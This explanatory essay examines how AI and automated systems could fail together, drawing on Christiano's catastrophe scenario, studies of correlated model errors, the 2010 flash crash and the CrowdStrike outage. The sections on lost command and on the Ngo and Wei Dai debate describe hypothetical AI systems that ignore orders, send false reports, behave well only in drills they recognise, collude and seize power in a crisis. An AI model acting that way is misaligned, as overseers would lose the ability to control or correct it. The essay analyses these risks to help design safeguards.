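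Suppose a cyberattack closes a country's largest port. The software that orders food for supermarkets learned from years when the port was open, so it sends lorries to the wrong places. Other systems plan fuel deliveries and warehouse shifts around those lorries, so they too face conditions unlike any in their training. Each failure makes conditions stranger for the systems that still work. People then make things worse, as shoppers hoard, drivers stay at home with their families, and firms stop honouring contracts they don't expect anyone to enforce. Engineers want to switch the software off and run things by hand, but few people remember how to do so.

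Christiano argues that once society could no longer recover from a catastrophe, any influence-seeking systems would stop behaving well, because they would gain more by controlling what was left. He sees this as the main difference from an ordinary accident, since people would still face powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. At the time, though, the catastrophe might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown or a war, partly because many people might sympathise with the AI systems.

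For a failure like this to be unrecoverable, three conditions have to hold:

- **Shared causes.** Many systems have the same weakness or respond to the same shock.
- **Tight connections.** One system's failure disrupts others faster than people can step in.
- **No human fallback.** People can't do the essential work themselves for long enough to repair the machines.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained in the comments that Christiano's account was too vague to show which shocks people could recover from. He asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and said he had become less confident in the scenario. The complaint is fair because the port example shows how disruption could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Christiano accepts that any precise version of the catastrophe is very unlikely.

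### When orders stop working

Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster. As armies, police forces and government offices automate, their leaders come to depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but the response may run into the same problem.

If a defence minister orders a fleet of drones back to base and they stay where they are, she can order another unit to disable them. But that order may also fail, because similar software passes on her orders, assigns the crews and reports the results. She may even receive a false report that the drones have landed. She would still have legal authority, but she would have lost *effective command*, the ability to make things happen by ordering them.

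The lack of a human fallback matters most, because a minister is still in command if she can phone a sergeant who can walk over and remove the machines' batteries. Shared causes of failure matter too. A general who wants to disobey has to persuade thousands of soldiers, some of whom will refuse, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all behave the same way. Governments could hold drills to check that their orders still take effect, but an influence-seeking system that recognised a drill would have good reason to obey during it.

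### Five safeguards with one weakness

Engineers often use several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail, an approach called *defence in depth*. Suppose a power company has five safeguards, each of which fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If they fail independently, all five fail together in 0.1⁵ of these situations, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose the five safeguards also run on the same software, and a fault in it disables all of them in 1% of dangerous situations. The chance that all five fail is then about one in 100, which is 1,000 times higher than if they failed independently. Someone who tested the safeguards one at a time would hardly notice, because each one's failure rate has risen only from 10% to about 11%. Halving the rate at which each safeguard fails on its own would barely help, since the shared fault would still disable them all 1% of the time.

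Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether techniques for aligning AI share weaknesses in this way. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might make a technique fail. For example, AI might improve in a sudden jump, models might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. Counting the entries in their table gives this:

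| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it can fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge a model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI judges the answers, using written rules | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and adjust a model's internal signals for things like honesty | 2 | 0 |
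| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AIs, and a new model learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but the other two also fail under the five conditions that make human feedback fail, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than it might think. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Together they cover every condition except the possibility that a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether engineers can combine the two.

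Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on judgement instead of measurement. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail at the same time. The score for iterated amplification may also be too low, because Dung and Mai write that AIs trained this way may deceive people or collude, but their table marks the technique as free of both problems. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail under different conditions.

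### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI from several companies may not prevent systems from failing together. There are few companies to choose from, since a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Different companies' models may also be less independent than they look.

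In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both got it wrong would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

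Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the models' agreement was error. But an applicant whom one model underrates is much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of employers would suggest.

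Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that results like these depend heavily on what counts as independent. Some questions are harder than others, so even unrelated models tend to fail on the same ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, the correlations shrank a lot, and some became slightly negative. However, their method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. They conclude that one can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

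If all five of a power company's safeguards fail at once, the emergency is the same whether the situation was hard for everyone or only for language models. The cause of the failure matters more when the company chooses a backup. A human operator may also fail in a situation that is hard for everyone, but could be a very good safeguard in one that is hard only for language models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Some of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would all miss each one by the same amount in the same direction.

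Similar behaviour can also be useful, if the systems are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value didn't explain. If this part has variance σ² for each model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the average of N models has variance

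σ² · ((1 − ρ)/N + ρ)

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In their data, averaging could remove only about half the variance, however many models were included. The correlation was higher for more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to it.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. Replacing random traders with AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. But when they gave every AI trader commentary claiming the stated value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all traders were AI. With one of the models, only 42% of orders pushed the price in the right direction. The experiment shows how one false input can cause systems that normally steady a market to disrupt it, although its design made a shared failure very likely,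 because each market used a single model and the commentary told the traders to use the lower value.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Real markets have had a similar failure involving much simpler programs. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes how, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then quickly rebounded. Prices were already volatile that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of a major share index. The company sold them through a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

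High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and passed many back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with this rule increases its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if most of the extra trading is the same contracts changing hands. Volume was in effect a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and it stopped being a good one when an accurate measure was most important.

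This could happen without the trading firms sharing any software, because they were all reacting to the same prices and many of them pulled back at the same time. The fall spread to shares because traders who make money by keeping the two markets in line sold shares as the contracts got cheaper. Buy orders for SPY, a fund that follows the same index, dropped to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

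At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buyers became more interested during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The fund company's program carried on selling until 2:51. So a simple machine stopped the fall, and traders who decided to buy again reversed it. Exchanges later cancelled some trades made at absurd prices. FIA, a futures industry trade body, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that the market had far fewer orders than before.

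The pause worked because somebody had designed it in advance and it didn't depend on the trading programs. It also helped that a market can safely stop for a few seconds, unlike a ventilator or an aircraft's controls.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. More than 8 million of them crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's customers with Mac or Linux machines had no trouble. CrowdStrike's own distribution system delivered the fault to each computer that crashed, and it didn't spread from one computer to another.

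CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the update got through because of a bug in the program the company used to check new updates. Staff trusted the check partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Customers could keep some computers on an older version of the software in case a new version was faulty, but that option didn't cover this type of update, so computers on different versions crashed together.

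CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't received it yet, but it couldn't alone repair machines that crashed every time they started, and many had to be fixed by hand. According to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), customers and partners worked round the clock alongside its own teams, and many systems were back within hours. More than 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

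In both cases, the failures had shared causes, and the 2010 crash also involved tightly connected markets. Neither case met the third condition, because people could still trade, repair computers and decide what to do next. The failed systems also had no aims of their own, so they didn't resist repair.

### Would the most powerful systems prevent a catastrophe?

Ngo also doubted that influence-seeking systems would have reason to cause a catastrophe. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, so they would police one another and strengthen the mechanisms that prevent disasters. He compared such a catastrophe to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. Society might not recover, but the coups wouldn't be likely unless the leaders could coordinate and make binding commitments to each other.

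Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that causing a catastrophe might become a faster or surer way for automated systems to gain influence than working within the rules. The systems might predict that people would eventually take back their influence. In the chaos, the systems could seize resources, or people might give them more power in the hope that they would help.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments are compatible. Suppose a system has 20% of all influence, and a catastrophe would give it a one in ten chance of ending up with 50% and otherwise leave it with nothing. On average, the catastrophe would leave it with 5%, so it would rather keep its 20%, as Ngo says. A system with only 2% would prefer the gamble if it cared only about averages. The larger system would too if it thought there was a 90% chance that people would soon take everything from it, because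 its current position would then also be worth only 2% on average. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest when the powerful systems expect to keep their influence and can stop the smaller ones from causing a catastrophe.

Wei Dai also doubted that the systems would need much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power without agreeing on a joint plan. Once central authority has collapsed, a commander who stays loyal may lose out to one who doesn't, and a large shock could have the same effect on AI systems. Ngo answered that systems trying to cause a catastrophe would still have to overcome others that opposed it. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does today, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He agreed that AI systems would probably reach that point eventually if alignment remained unsolved,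 but he was very unsure.

This seems a good argument against expecting a deliberate catastrophe while power is widely spread. It applies less to accidents, since a cascade can start without anyone wanting it, as in 2010. But an accident alone doesn't explain why people couldn't rebuild afterwards.

### What a manual fallback costs, and who pays

Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand many automated systems failing together without a large effort to depend less on fragile machines, and he warns that this effort might be very expensive. The cost depends on how much work people need to be able to do by hand, and for how long.

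Suppose a hospital with 1,000 staff has everyone work without automated systems on one day in 20, and they get half as much done on those days. The hospital loses 2.5% of its output, so it needs about 26 more people to treat the same number of patients. The hospital pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to others, such as neighbouring hospitals that would otherwise have to take its patients in an emergency. A competitor that skips these practice days has lower costs in every year without a disaster.

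Slower updates also delay protection against new kinds of attack. After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike promised to send updates of this type to a small group of computers first. If it had tried the faulty one on 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. It skipped this precaution, and its customers did much of the repair work. But the company designed these updates to respond quickly to new attacks, and most customers will now wait a little longer for them.

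Dung and Mai use the term *safety tax* for what developers give up to make AI safe, often performance. They doubt that private AI companies will accept a high safety tax, because they could fall behind their competitors, and think publicly funded projects may be better placed to accept one. A similar argument applies to manual fallbacks. If a government requires every hospital to practise using them, no hospital loses business by doing so, and patients or taxpayers pay for the practice.

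A fallback doesn't have to replace every automated system. The worst of the CrowdStrike failure was over within about ten days, and a hospital can prepare for an outage of that length with printed records, spare equipment and staff who have practised. Preparing for a breakdown that the machines prolong would cost far more, because the hospital would have to employ enough people to work without them indefinitely.
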